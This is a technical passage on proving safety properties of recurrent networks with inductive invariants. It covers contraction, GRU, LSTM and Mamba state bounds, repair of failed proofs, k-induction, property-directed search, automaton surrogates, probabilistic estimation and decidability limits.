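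A network with 64 units has 2,080 unknowns in P and 64 in Λ, and the block matrix has 128 rows. The test covers every combination of slopes between 0 and 1 at once, so the solver doesn't have to split into the 2⁶⁴ combinations of active and inactive units. But many of these slope combinations never occur in the network, so the test can fail on a network that does contract. Revay and colleagues point out that matrix inequalities also become slow to solve for large networks.

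A network can have an invariant without being contracting. It is enough that states far from the centre move inwards, even if two nearby states sometimes drift apart. Revay and colleagues note that a richer set of multipliers is valid for proving only that the state stays bounded, so a verifier may find an invariant ellipsoid for a network that fails the contraction test.

Once the ellipsoid is known, checking the property for a linear output requires no solver. The largest value of a weighted sum vᵀh over a disc of radius R centred at 0 is R times the length of v, and a similar formula gives the maximum over an ellipsoid.

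### Why a GRU stays between −1 and 1

The gates in a gated network multiply parts of the state, so a step is no longer a fixed linear map followed by activations with bounded slopes. According to *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025), methods based on quadratic constraints like the one above are less conservative than the alternatives but limited to ungated networks. Most results for GRUs and LSTMs rely on cruder bounds on the size of each term.

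The simplest one gives a GRU an invariant for free. With z for the update gate and h̃ for the candidate, each coordinate follows

h′ = zh + (1 − z)h̃.

The gate lies between 0 and 1, so the new value is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate. The candidate is a tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1, and if the old value does too, so does the new one. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove this for any weights and inputs. They also show that a GRU whose state starts outside this range moves steadily inwards and enters it after finitely many steps. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, prove the same for the minimal gated unit, which uses one gate in place of the GRU's two and has two-thirds as many parameters.

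As with an ordinary tanh network, a box that ignores the weights is often too large to prove anything useful. The averaging argument can also justify a smaller box. If every state in the smaller box produces a candidate in that box, then the box is an invariant regardless of the update gate, because each unit's new value lies between its old value and its candidate. For example, suppose a one-unit GRU has a recurrent weight of 0.5 in its candidate, and the input and bias together contribute at most 0.1 in magnitude. When h is between −0.2 and 0.2, the candidate is at most tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.197 in magnitude, so a state that starts in that interval never leaves it.

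### Why the LSTM bound is so loose

The cell state of an LSTM has no such protection. Its update is

c′ = fc + ic̃,

where the forget gate f and the input gate i are separate. Nothing forces them to add up to 1, so the cell can keep almost all of its old value and add a full new one. If f is at most F and i is at most G, and the candidate c̃ lies between −1 and 1, then the new cell state is at most F times the old bound plus G. The formula for the ball applies again, with r = F and d = G:

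|c| ≤ G/(1 − F).

With G = 1 and F = 0.99, the bound is 100. The linear template from RnnVerify lets the cell state grow by 1 per step, so its bound is tighter until about step 100. A range of −100 to 100 also makes any relaxation of the gate products very loose.

The bound is very sensitive to the weights. The forget gate is a sigmoid of a weighted sum, and if that sum can be as large as s, then 1/(1 − F) equals 1 + eˢ. A sum of 4.6 gives a gate of 0.99 and a bound of about 100. Doubling the sum to 9.2 raises the bound to about 9,900.

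In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) tighten the bound on c by repeatedly using it to compute a smaller one. The gates depend on the vector h, which passes to the other layers, and the usual calculation assumes only that h lies between −1 and 1. But h is the output gate times tanh(c), so a bound on c gives a smaller range for h. That lowers the largest possible values of the gates and the candidate, which in turn gives a smaller bound on c. Every set in this shrinking sequence is an invariant, so the calculation can stop at any point, as with narrowing.

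For example, suppose a one-unit LSTM has a recurrent weight of 1 for every gate and the candidate, and its inputs and biases contribute at most 0.2 to each pre-activation. The first bound on the cell state is 2.77, the next two are 1.95 and 1.75, and the sequence settles near 1.60. The refinement makes little difference if the inputs and bias alone can bring the forget gate close to 1, because shrinking h then barely changes the gate.

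### State-space models

A state-space model uses a linear recurrence, so its state passes from step to step without going through a tanh or a ReLU. Mamba, a family of such models that can replace the transformer in language modelling, makes this recurrence depend on the input. In the original design, as summarised in *TIDES* (2026), each coordinate of the state has a fixed negative number a, which sets how fast that coordinate decays, while the step size Δ and the weights on the input depend on the current token.

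The model discretises the differential equation dh/dt = ah + bx. Over a step of length Δ, the old state shrinks by the factor exp(aΔ). The discretisation rule determines how the input enters, which changes the invariant.

One standard rule, zero-order hold, treats the input as constant during the step and solves the equation exactly:

h′ = exp(aΔ)h + (1 − exp(aΔ))·bx/|a|.

This is a weighted average again. If |bx| is at most M, the state stays between −M/|a| and M/|a| for any step sizes, even if an adversary chooses a new one at every step.

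The Mamba paper gave this rule, but according to *Mamba-3* (2026), the released code for the first two versions used a further approximation called exponential-Euler. It replaces the second term with Δbx:

h′ = exp(aΔ)h + Δbx.

The two weights no longer add up to 1. Take a = −1, M = 1 and a constant step size of 0.1. If bx is always 1, the state approaches 0.1/(1 − exp(−0.1)), which is about 1.05. A proof from the paper's equation that the state never exceeds 1 would therefore not hold for the code.

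A correct bound for exponential-Euler is ΔM/(1 − exp(aΔ)), evaluated at the largest step size because the expression grows with Δ. It therefore requires an upper limit on the step size, whereas zero-order hold doesn't. The calculation must also use the same Δ in the decay factor and the input term. If Δ ranges from 0.001 to 0.1, the correct bound is still 1.05. Bounding the two terms separately, as one does for an LSTM, gives 100 because it pairs the slowest decay with the largest input term, which occur at different step sizes.

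*Mamba-3* uses a trapezoidal rule, which splits the input term between the current token and the previous one, so an invariant has to treat the previous input as part of the state. The exponential-Euler bound still holds because the two parts together contribute at most ΔM.

Because the step size and input weights depend only on the token, two runs on the same tokens apply the same decay factor, and the gap between their states shrinks at every step. A single layer of this kind is contracting whenever its step size has a positive lower bound. In a deep model, each layer's input comes from the layers below it, so finding the bound M requires analyzing those layers, including any convolutions and gates between them.

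Some state-space models, including TIDES, use complex numbers for a. Each complex number rotates and shrinks a pair of real coordinates, like the matrix W above, so a disc is the natural invariant for the pair. With a rotation of 45 degrees and a factor of 0.9, no box, however large, would be invariant, because there is no tanh to limit the corners.

### Stability conditions and their cost in accuracy

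One can train a network to satisfy a condition that guarantees a small invariant, instead of analysing it after training. The control literature uses two such guarantees. Input-to-state stability means that bounded inputs keep the state bounded and that the influence of the starting state on this bound fades. Incremental input-to-state stability, which is stricter and close to contraction, means that the gap between any two runs eventually depends only on the difference between their inputs.

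Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, derived conditions for the first guarantee. Let F, G and O be upper estimates of the forget, input and output gates, computed from the weights, and let U be the size of the candidate's recurrent weights. An LSTM is input-to-state stable if

(1 + O)F < 1 and (1 + O)GU < 1.

These conditions are easy to check but very restrictive. The estimate for a gate is never below 0.5, so the first condition requires F to be below two-thirds. The cell then loses at least a third of its contents at every step, and less than 2% remains after ten steps. Many LSTMs begin training with a forget-gate bias of 1, which puts F at 0.73 or more and violates the condition.

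Bonassi and colleagues trained a five-cell LSTM under these conditions to predict the acidity in a simulated chemical reactor. It scored a fit of 98%, where 100% is a perfect match, but they report no results from an unconstrained network for comparison. They acknowledge that the state bound implied by stability may be too loose to use. For the safety check, they ran the network on 2,964 random scenarios and took the largest output as the limit. This supports the statistical claim that at most 1% of runs drawn in the same way exceed the limit, with a one-in-a-million chance that the claim is wrong. The claim does not cover inputs that an adversary picks.

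In the GRU study, Bonassi and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks and trained two networks with three layers of seven units, enforcing the incremental condition on only one of them. The constrained network had an average fit of 97.05%, compared with 97.21% for the other, and took 640 passes through the training data instead of 383. The unconstrained network exceeded the condition's limit of zero by more than 3,000. It may still have been stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* attributes the condition's conservatism to the use of worst-case norms.

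Newer results on real data show a larger loss of accuracy. De Carli and colleagues used Silverbox, a set of measurements from an electronic circuit that behaves like a weight on a nonlinear spring. On the full version of one standard test, their stable minimal gated network had an error of 6.88 millivolts, and the best stable GRU they could train had an error of 24.38. A survey they cite reports errors of 2.80 for an ordinary GRU and 4.88 for a simple recurrent network. The stable minimal gated network's error is about two and a half times the ordinary GRU's, though De Carli and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the results for the ordinary networks came from another study.

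Their experiments on the acidity task suggest that the training method matters too. Over 30 runs, networks trained in the ordinary way never satisfied the incremental condition. Adding a penalty to the training loss and starting from weights that already satisfied the condition lowered accuracy only slightly. Forcing the weights back into an allowed set after every update kept the networks inside the stable region most reliably, but sharply reduced accuracy.

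The shrinking sets of Yoshihara and colleagues also relax the incremental condition for LSTMs. This condition uses a two-by-two matrix that bounds how the gaps in c and h evolve, and an LSTM satisfies it if the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The first set in the sequence gives a condition that Terzi and co-authors published in 2021. On 20 randomly initialised networks, using the set 20 steps later reduced the spectral radius by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then met the condition. The improvement was much smaller on networks trained to predict the water level in a pair of tanks, where requiring faster convergence also increased the prediction error.

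### Networks that contract by construction

A training penalty can fail to make a network contract, so contraction has to be checked afterwards. Revay and colleagues avoid both problems with a parameterization in which every network contracts. Their recurrent equilibrium network combines a linear state update with a layer of activations whose outputs solve an equation like those in equilibrium networks.

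Verifying a given network requires finding P and Λ that make a certain matrix positive definite. Revay and colleagues instead start with a positive definite matrix and derive the network from it. They take an arbitrary matrix X and compute XᵀX + εI, where ε is a small positive number and I is the identity. The result is positive definite for every X. They then divide it into blocks and read off the network's weights, together with P and Λ. Training can adjust X freely by ordinary gradient descent, and the network is contracting at every step.

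Because the matrix P comes with the network, anyone who knows the range of the inputs can compute d and r and write down an invariant ellipsoid without searching for one. This ellipsoid may still be too large to prove the property, since its construction does not take the property into account. A designer can also fix the rate of contraction in advance, or limit how strongly the output responds to a change in the input.

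*R2DN* (2025) proposes a variant with no inner equation to solve at each step. The designer can replace the equation with any feed-forward network whose output never changes by more than its input does, including a convolutional one.

A contracting network can still be part of an unstable system. If it controls a machine, its outputs influence its later inputs, so the assumption that the inputs stay within a fixed range needs a separate proof. Limits on how strongly the output responds to the input can help, because control theory has standard results about connecting components with such limits.

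### How much memory contraction allows

The main objection to all these methods is that a contracting network loses information about earlier inputs. If r is 0.9, half a percent of any difference between two states remains after 50 steps of identical input. A task that depends on the first word of a long document, or on whether someone pressed a switch an hour ago, requires that difference to last. Yoshihara and colleagues expect their constraints to reduce accuracy more on tasks that depend more on long-term memory.

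Choosing r closer to 1 lets the network remember for longer. With r = 0.99, a difference takes 69 steps to halve, and with r = 0.999 it takes 693. But the radius of the invariant ball is d/(1 − r), so it grows from 100d to 1,000d. The GRU condition creates a similar conflict. If the update gate can reach 0.99, so that the network can hold on to a value, and the candidate can come close to 1 or −1, the condition requires the recurrent weights into that gate to add up to at most about 0.02 for each unit.

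A contracting network can still remember inputs exactly for a fixed number of steps. A delay line stores the last N inputs in N slots, so its state grows with N. At every step it moves each input to the next slot and drops the oldest. Moving the values doesn't by itself shrink the ordinary distance between two states. But if the distance gives each slot slightly less weight than the one before, two states get closer at every step given the same inputs, so the delay line is contracting. Revay and colleagues show that their networks include such delay lines.

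A model of a physical system may lose no accuracy by forgetting the distant past. Water tanks, for example, settle to levels that depend on recent flows, so a model of them doesn't need older data. Bonassi and colleagues draw this conclusion from their GRU experiment, in which the system was itself stable. The effect of the starting state fades in tanks, reactors and damped circuits alike, so these experiments don't measure how forgetting affects accuracy on tasks that need long memory.

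Forgetting can also be a safety property, because after a sensor fault a contracting network's state converges to the one it would have had without the fault. Yoshihara and colleagues define the recovery time as the number of steps until the output is again within a chosen tolerance, and derive an upper bound on it from the weights alone. An invariant alone gives no such guarantee once an input has violated the invariant's assumptions.

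None of these replies helps with a network that must store an answer indefinitely. Such a network has several stable states that must stay distinct under identical inputs, so it can't contract under any measure of distance. It can still have an invariant, as every GRU does, but the proof can't rely on contraction.

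## Finding why a proof failed and repairing the invariant

The smallest network that stores an answer indefinitely has one hidden unit:

h′ = tanh(2h + x), with x between −0.1 and 0.1.

The hidden state h starts at +1 or −1, and its sign is the stored bit. Suppose the property is that h always stays at least 0.5 away from 0, so that a later layer can read the bit. This property is true, but if a verifier tries the interval from −1 to 1 as the invariant, the induction query passes and the property query returns h = 0 as a counterexample, so the proof fails.

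A failed proof alone doesn't show whether the network is faulty or the invariant set is unsuitable. Even when the network satisfies the property, the proof can fail for four common reasons: the set has the wrong shape, the relaxation of the activations is too loose, the set leaves out relations between units, or the query allows inputs that can't follow one another.

### Searching for a real violation

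A single run that breaks the property ends the investigation, so the first step is to search for one. Random simulation takes the least effort but can easily miss a violation. For example, the halving neuron, h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x) with inputs between −3 and 3, violates the claim that h never exceeds 5.9, because six inputs of 3 in a row take h from 0 to 5.906. With inputs drawn uniformly at random from that range, however, h exceeds 5.9 less than once in a billion steps on average.

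A gradient-based attack can find such a sequence. It computes how the final output responds to each input, shifts every input to bring the output closer to the bad outcome, and repeats. For the halving neuron, a larger input never lowers a later state, so the attack pushes the inputs towards 3. On larger networks the attack can get stuck, so testers usually restart it from many random sequences. An exact solver can then check a short unrolling to determine whether the bad outcome is possible in the first few steps.

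The attack can also try to steer the network from its initial state to the hidden state that the solver returned for the failed query. If it reaches a state returned by the property query, the property is false. If it reaches a counterexample to induction, the proposed set isn't an invariant, but a larger set may still prove the property.

Even an unsuccessful search is useful. Every hidden state it visits is reachable, so every correct invariant has to contain all of them.

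### The shape of the set

Any invariant of the chosen shape that contains the simulated states must also contain the smallest set of that shape around them. If this smallest set contains a state that breaks the property, no invariant of that shape can prove the property. This holds for boxes, for polyhedra with fixed face directions and for convex sets in general. The test needs only simulation and, for convex sets, a linear program to check whether some state that breaks the property is a weighted average of simulated states.

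For the stored bit, simulated states cluster near 0.96 and −0.96. Every convex set of real numbers is an interval, and any interval that covers both clusters contains 0, so no convex set works.

The proof works with two separate sets, one for each starting value. If h is at least 0.5, its smallest possible new value is tanh(1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.72, so "h at least 0.5" is an invariant for runs that start at +1. By symmetry, "h at most −0.5" is an invariant for runs that start at −1. Any threshold from 0.11 to 0.94 also works. Each set must be an invariant by itself. A proof that no step leaves the union of the two would show that h stays away from 0, but it wouldn't rule out a jump from 0.9 to −0.9, which would flip the bit.

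The computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of bits. A network with n such units has 2ⁿ possible starting states, one for each combination of signs. Any two of these states differ in some unit, and that unit is 0 halfway between them, so a convex piece can contain only one of them. The invariant therefore needs 2ⁿ pieces, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 18 quintillion for 64.

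Writing the invariant unit by unit avoids this list. The statement "each unit is at least 0.5 or at most −0.5" describes the same 2ⁿ pieces with n short conditions. If the units don't influence each other, 2n small checks prove that every bit is preserved. The bits are also preserved if the magnitudes of the weights from the other units add up to at most 0.35, because the worst new value is then tanh(0.55), just above 0.5. With stronger connections, whether one bit is preserved may depend on the others, and a solver may again have to go through the combinations.

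A set can also have the wrong shape even when it has no gap in the middle. For the rotating network in the previous section, every small box fails the induction query, but a small disc passes. RnnVerify's linear bounds have the wrong shape over time, which you can see when the bound keeps rising after the simulated values have levelled off.

### Looseness in the relaxation

You can test the relaxation by running the network once on the state and input that the verifier reports. If the real result is acceptable, the violation exists only in the relaxed problem.

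For example, suppose one step of a network outputs ReLU(h + 0.5) − ReLU(h), with h between −1 and 1, and the output must stay below 0.6. The output never exceeds 0.5, so the property holds. But a verifier that encloses each ReLU in a triangle reports a violation at h = 0, with an output of 0.75 instead of the true 0.5. Splitting the range of h at 0 removes this false violation. When h is positive, both ReLUs are active and the output is exactly 0.5. When h is negative, the second ReLU is zero, and the triangle around the first bounds the output by 0.5.

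Some verifiers return "unknown" without a state to test. One can then halve the range of one unit and compare the bounds before and after. If the bounds tighten a lot, the relaxation probably caused the failure, but if they barely change, more splitting is unlikely to help.

Each split doubles the number of subproblems, so splitting ten units produces up to 1,024. Lin and Hong split only at the time steps that matter most, which they choose with SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among the quantities that influenced it. An induction query has only one time step, so applying the same idea would mean ranking units instead. Ryou and colleagues avoid the doubling by adjusting the bounding planes with gradient descent, but the result can't be tighter than the best planes for the unsplit range.

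### Lost relations between units

Some spurious counterexamples pass this test because the network behaves badly from the reported state. You can recognize them by a combination of values that never occurs in simulation, although each value is normal by itself.

Suppose two copies of the halving neuron, h₁ and h₂, receive the same input and both start at 0, so they are always equal. The network outputs their difference, which must stay below 0.1. The box in which both lie between 0 and 6 is an invariant, but the property query can return h₁ = 6 and h₂ = 0, and the two units can then differ by 3 one step later. The difference h₁ − h₂ is 6 in this counterexample but 0 in every simulated state.

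A constraint on the difference h₁ − h₂ repairs the invariant. If the difference lies between −0.05 and 0.05, it lies between −0.025 and 0.025 after one step, because the step halves the gap and ReLU can't widen it. The new constraint is therefore inductive, with a margin of 0.025 on each side, and it proves the property.

Adding such constraints for every pair quickly increases the computation needed. A layer of 64 units has 2,016 pairs, and upper and lower bounds on each sum and difference would add 8,064 constraints. These constraints also tie the units together, which makes the induction query harder to solve. It is usually better to start with the few pairs that look abnormal in the counterexamples.

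### Inputs that can't follow one another

An induction query lets the input take any allowed value at every step, regardless of earlier inputs. Suppose a unit responds to sudden rises in a temperature reading x. The network stores the previous reading as p, and the unit computes d′ = ReLU(x − p). If readings lie between −3 and 3, the query allows d to reach 6, which requires the temperature to jump from −3 to 3 in one step.

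This cause can be tested by narrowing the input range or fixing the input, then running the query again. If the query now passes, the next step is to check whether the inputs in the original counterexample could occur in that order. Here, if the sensor can change by at most 0.1 per step, adding "x − p lies between −0.1 and 0.1" to the query reduces the bound on d from 6 to 0.1.

This was easy because the network already stored the last reading. If a network doesn't store it, the verifier has to add it as an extra state variable, and the query grows by one variable for each input stored this way. The proof then also depends on the claim about the sensor, so a fault that makes the reading jump would invalidate the proof. For a controller, the missing information is usually the state of the machine, and the fix is to include a model of the machine in each step.

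### Adding constraints from counterexamples

Once the cause is clear, the counterexamples can guide the repair. For the halving neuron with a second unit, g′ = ReLU(h), the claim that g is at most 6 is true but isn't inductive by itself. The solver may return the counterexample h = 7 and g = 0.

Excluding only that state doesn't help, because the solver can return h = 6.99 next, so the repair has to exclude a whole region. Since g has no effect on the next state, the new constraint can limit only h. The constraint "h is at most c" works only for c = 6. If c is smaller, the bound on h isn't inductive, and if c is larger, the bound on g still fails. If the claim were that g is at most 6.1, any c from 6 to 6.1 would work.

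Simulation narrows the choice of constraint before the solver runs. The starting state and every simulated state must satisfy the new constraint, so a run that reaches h = 5.906 rules out any c below 5.906. The solver then checks the remaining candidates together with the existing constraints. A new constraint may itself fail the induction query and need another constraint to support it, and this process is not guaranteed to end.

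Each constraint removes part of a set that is too large, whereas strategy iteration uses counterexamples to enlarge one that is too small.

### Induction over several steps

Induction over k steps, or k-induction, can also prove the claim about g without a bound on h. Ordinary induction assumes that the property holds at one step and proves it at the next, while k-induction assumes that it holds at k consecutive steps and proves it at the one after. k-induction also requires a separate check that the first k states of every run satisfy the property.

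With k = 2, the proof assumes that g is at most 6 at two consecutive steps. Since g equals the previous step's h, h is at most 6 at the first step. Then h is also at most 6 at the second step, and so g is at most 6 at the third. The old counterexample, h = 7 and g = 0, is ruled out because it makes g equal to 7 at the second step, which violates the assumption.

The drawback is that the query contains k copies of the network. This is a form of unrolling, but k does not grow with the horizon.

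For some properties, k-induction fails for every k. Suppose the stored bit starts at h = +1 and the property is that h always stays above 0. The network never reaches h = 0.05 from +1, but the k-induction query can start there. Inputs of about −0.05 can then hold h at 0.05 for any number of steps before an input of −0.1 takes it to 0, violating the property. The stronger claim that h is at least 0.5 can be proved by ordinary induction. In a contracting network, the effect of an unreachable starting state fades, so increasing k is more likely to work.

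Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built k-induction into a tool called whiRL 2.0. The tool alternates between searching for a violation within k steps of the start and trying a proof by k-induction. It raises k until one succeeds or time runs out. The networks they verified have no memory and receive recent history as ordinary inputs. Their outputs affect later inputs only through the environment.

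One of these networks, Aurora, decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. It receives three measurements for each of its last ten decisions and has a single hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions remain excellent, by showing that it can't go two steps in a row without raising it. That proof took a few seconds. Proving that Aurora eventually lowers the rate if conditions remain poor required k = 5 and about 4.5 hours.

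A third proof showed that Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, lowers the resolution in poor conditions before the download ends. The proof took about 20 minutes with k = 1 and assumed that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The previous version of the tool had found neither a proof nor a violation.

In such a query, consecutive inputs to Aurora share nine of their ten past decisions. Amir and colleagues require these to match across the copies of the network, which rules out many impossible sequences. They also treat every state of Aurora as a possible starting state, so every state in the query is reachable. A recurrent network lacks this advantage because its hidden state in the query can take values that no input history produces.

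whiRL 2.0 can also search for what Amir and colleagues call invariants. The user chooses some inputs or outputs, and the tool uses binary search to find how far a bound can tighten before the verifier finds a violation. For example, it can limit how much Aurora ever lowers its rate when conditions are excellent. These results describe one evaluation of the network over a range of inputs, so they are closer to the answer to a property query than to a set that no step can leave.

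### Splitting the set during the check

Splitting can also make a check easier without changing the invariant. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) uses splitting to check an invariant that the user supplies. The controllers are feed-forward ReLU networks, so here too the memory is in the environment.

In their test, a controller steers an object on a plane. At each step, the object moves by a tenth of the controller's two outputs. The proposed invariant is a rectangle inside the safe region. A general-purpose solver can handle the equations of motion but struggles with a large network, while a network verifier can't express the equations of motion. Zhou and Tripakis therefore divide the work. For a given rectangle, the network verifier computes a range that contains every possible output. The solver then examines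 where the object can go with outputs in that range:

- If it always lands inside the invariant, this rectangle passes.
- If it always lands outside, the proposed invariant isn't inductive and the algorithm stops.
- Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the rectangle into four and repeats the process on each part.

The proof must keep each range of outputs together with its own rectangle. Zhou and Tripakis show why with a counter that runs from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0. The controller outputs −1 to add one and 1 to reset. If the proof records only that the output is −1 or 1, it has to allow −1 when the counter is at 3, which leads to 4. Recording −1 for states 0 to 2 and 1 for state 3 rules out that step.

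The table gives times in seconds for some of their controllers, each with two hidden layers, and a limit of one hour.

| Neurons per layer | Single query | Split query | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.6 | 0.73 | 12 |
| 48 | 410 | 0.52 | 10 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.42 | 8 |
| 64 | over 3,600 | 0.76 | 15 |
| 128 | over 3,600 | 2.21 (refuted) | 64 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.94 | 38 |

Part of this speedup comes from the choice of baseline, since the single query went to a general-purpose solver not designed for networks. But the number of splits doesn't grow steadily with the network's size, which suggests the difficulty depends more on how tightly the invariant fits. When the object's speed could also vary unpredictably, the split query still proved all nine proposed invariants, in at most 5.23 seconds.

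The algorithm may never finish. If some step lands exactly on the edge of the invariant, a loose range can extend past it however small the rectangle is. An invariant with a margin makes this less likely.

For the controller with 128 neurons per layer, the algorithm showed that the rectangle isn't inductive, but the object may still stay in the safe region forever. In an appendix, Zhou and Tripakis ran two tools that propagate sets, NNV and JuliaReach, for 50 steps on the same task. Both proved this controller safe for that period, though JuliaReach used a continuous-time version of the task. They also write there that the invariant method verified safety in every scenario, which can't be right for this controller, because its safety over unlimited time remains unproved. Each set-propagation tool was too loose to prove safety for two controllers of other sizes that the invariant method proved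 safe.

Applying the method to a recurrent network would mean splitting the hidden state too. Halving every dimension of a 64-unit hidden state gives 2⁶⁴ pieces, so the algorithm would have to pick a few units to split, as Lin and Hong do.

### Property-directed search

Repairing a set one counterexample at a time can waste effort on states irrelevant to the property. Property-directed search instead starts from the bad states and works backwards. Engineers developed it for hardware circuits, where it is called IC3. None of the recurrent-network tools described so far uses it.

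The method keeps a series of sets, where set t contains every state that the network can reach in at most t steps. When the last set contains a bad state, the method checks whether any state in the previous set leads to it and, if so, repeats the check on that earlier state. If the chain reaches an initial state, the violation is real. If no state in the previous set leads to the one being checked, that state is unreachable, and the method removes a region around it from the sets concerned. The search ends when two consecutive sets are equal, because no step can then leave them. Each check involves only one step of the network.

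A state with g = 7 would violate the claim that g is at most 6, and it requires h = 7 one step earlier. After one step h is at most 3, so the method can record a constraint that excludes h = 7. The constraint "h is at most 6" is inductive, so the search can stop if the method picks it. But if the method always picks the tightest limit, starting with "h is at most 3", it never finishes, for the same reason that ordinary set propagation doesn't.

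The search for an invariant of a circuit eventually ends even if it makes poor choices, because the circuit has finitely many states. A real-valued hidden state has infinitely many possible values, so success depends on choosing large enough regions.

### An automaton in place of the network

If every repair fails, one can accept a weaker guarantee. In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) learn a finite automaton that imitates the network. The automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input symbol. They call the method property-directed because the specification guides the learning; the method is unrelated to IC3.

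The learner runs the network on chosen sequences, builds an automaton that matches the network's outputs, and compares the automaton with the specification. If the automaton allows a forbidden sequence, the learner runs the network on that sequence. If the network allows it too, the violation is real; otherwise, the learner corrects the automaton. When the automaton satisfies the specification, the learner tests it against the network on random sequences. If the two never disagree, the learner reports that the network probably satisfies the specification as well.

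An automaton suits networks that store bits. If the bit network receives only the commands +3 for "on", −3 for "off" and 0 for "hold", a two-state automaton describes it completely, and the gap between the two groups of hidden states causes no difficulty. With n independent bits, the automaton may still need 2ⁿ states. The method also requires a finite set of input symbols, so real-valued inputs must be rounded first.

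A violation found this way can reveal a pattern. If the recurrent weight were 0.9 instead of 2, the state would fade during a long series of holds. A failing sequence would then pass through a loop in the automaton, and repeating the loop would give longer sequences to test on the network. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier version of the work, calls such patterns faulty flows.

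A positive answer depends on the random sequences. If the network violated the specification on at least one in a thousand of them, 4,605 independent samples would miss every violation with a probability of just under 1%. This guarantee covers only sequences drawn in the same way, so an adversary may still know of one that fails. *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* describes a related method that directly learns the set of sequences on which the network violates the specification. If the learned set is empty, the method gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation; otherwise, the network certainly violates the specification.

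### Estimating how many hidden states lead to a violation

*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) keeps the hidden state but estimates safety instead of proving it. Its tool, RNN-ProVe, is for networks that have learned to choose actions in a partly hidden environment. For a given situation, such as an agent standing next to an obstacle, RNN-ProVe estimates what share of the plausible hidden states would lead to a bad action.

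The tool works in three stages:

1. During training, it records which hidden states occur in each situation.
2. It trains a second network, a classifier, to judge whether a hidden state is plausible in a given situation.
3. It draws random hidden states from the whole allowed range, keeps those that the classifier accepts, runs the policy once on each, and counts the bad actions.

The number of samples follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples can stray from its true value. To estimate a share to within ε with a failure probability of at most δ, one needs at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, or about 10,370 for ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005. The tool applies the same formula to the examples used to measure the classifier's error. The total margin is the measured error plus both sampling errors.

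Marzari and Marchesini tested the method on gated recurrent networks in two tasks. In one, an agent crosses a grid without hitting obstacles. In the other, two agents push a box together. The table shows the average share of bad actions with a million random samples before filtering. For the box task, the tool reports the worse agent's share. The baseline uses the same classifier but computes bounds on the network instead of sampling.

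| Task | Hidden units | Baseline | Without classifier | RNN-ProVe | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 4 | 1.43% | 23.87% | 1.42% | ±1.00 |
| 8 × 8 grid | 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | ±1.05 |
| 16 × 16 grid | 12 | timeout | 4.94% | 0.79% | ±2.61 |
| Box, 10 × 10 | 16 | not applicable | not reported | 1.18% | ±1.76 |
| Box, 20 × 20 | 32 | not applicable | not reported | 1.73% | ±2.12 |

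On the smallest grid, the classifier accepted only about 13% of the random states, and leaving it out raised the apparent share of bad actions from about 1.4% to 24%. A box around the hidden states can therefore be very misleading without the classifier. The final sampling took less than 0.05 seconds in every task, while the baseline took 216 seconds on the smallest grid and exceeded its 45-minute limit on the largest.

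In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero or several times higher than estimated. More sampling would help little on the largest grid, because the classifier's measured error alone contributes 1.64 points.

The stated margins are also less reliable than they look. Marzari and Marchesini prove their bound for the share of bad states in the whole hidden-state range, but the tool reports the share among states that the classifier accepts. On the largest grid, the classifier accepted about 13% of the samples. If it misclassified 1.64% of all samples, up to 13% of the accepted ones could be implausible, and the estimate could be wrong by far more than 2.61 points. The classifier's error rate may also be higher on random hidden states than on the held-out examples used to measure it.

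RNN-ProVe samples hidden states evenly, so even with a perfect classifier, a 1% share of bad states doesn't mean that the agent errs 1% of the time. The agent could visit those states constantly or almost never. The method also assumes that the agent visited enough of the plausible states during training, and that situations, observations and actions come from finite sets.

The best evidence for the classifier comes from the 4 × 4 grid, where the researchers could determine exactly which hidden states were possible. Using these exact states, the baseline gave 1.44%, almost the same as with the classifier. On the 8 × 8 grid, both methods used the same classifier, so their close match supports only the sampling.

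## What no invariant procedure can guarantee

No tool, present or future, can make every search for an invariant end. The guarantees a tool can give depend on which of four questions it has to answer. The table shows how difficult each question is when every step is piecewise linear.

| Question | Setting | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is this polyhedron an inductive invariant? | One step of a ReLU network | coNP-complete |
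| Does any invariant with these face directions prove the property? | Steps described by linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", over the real numbers | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does any polyhedral invariant prove the property? | Programs with linear assignments and linear tests, over the integers or the rationals | Undecidable |
| Does the property hold at every step, with no time limit? | Recurrent ReLU networks with rational weights | Undecidable |

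A problem is undecidable if no algorithm always stops with the correct answer. CoNP-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are decidable, but every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP, and researchers generally believe it is larger than either.

Undecidability applies to a whole class of networks, so it doesn't rule out a proof for any particular one. A sound tool can verify many of them, but on some it must return "unknown" or run forever.

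### A stack of bits in one number

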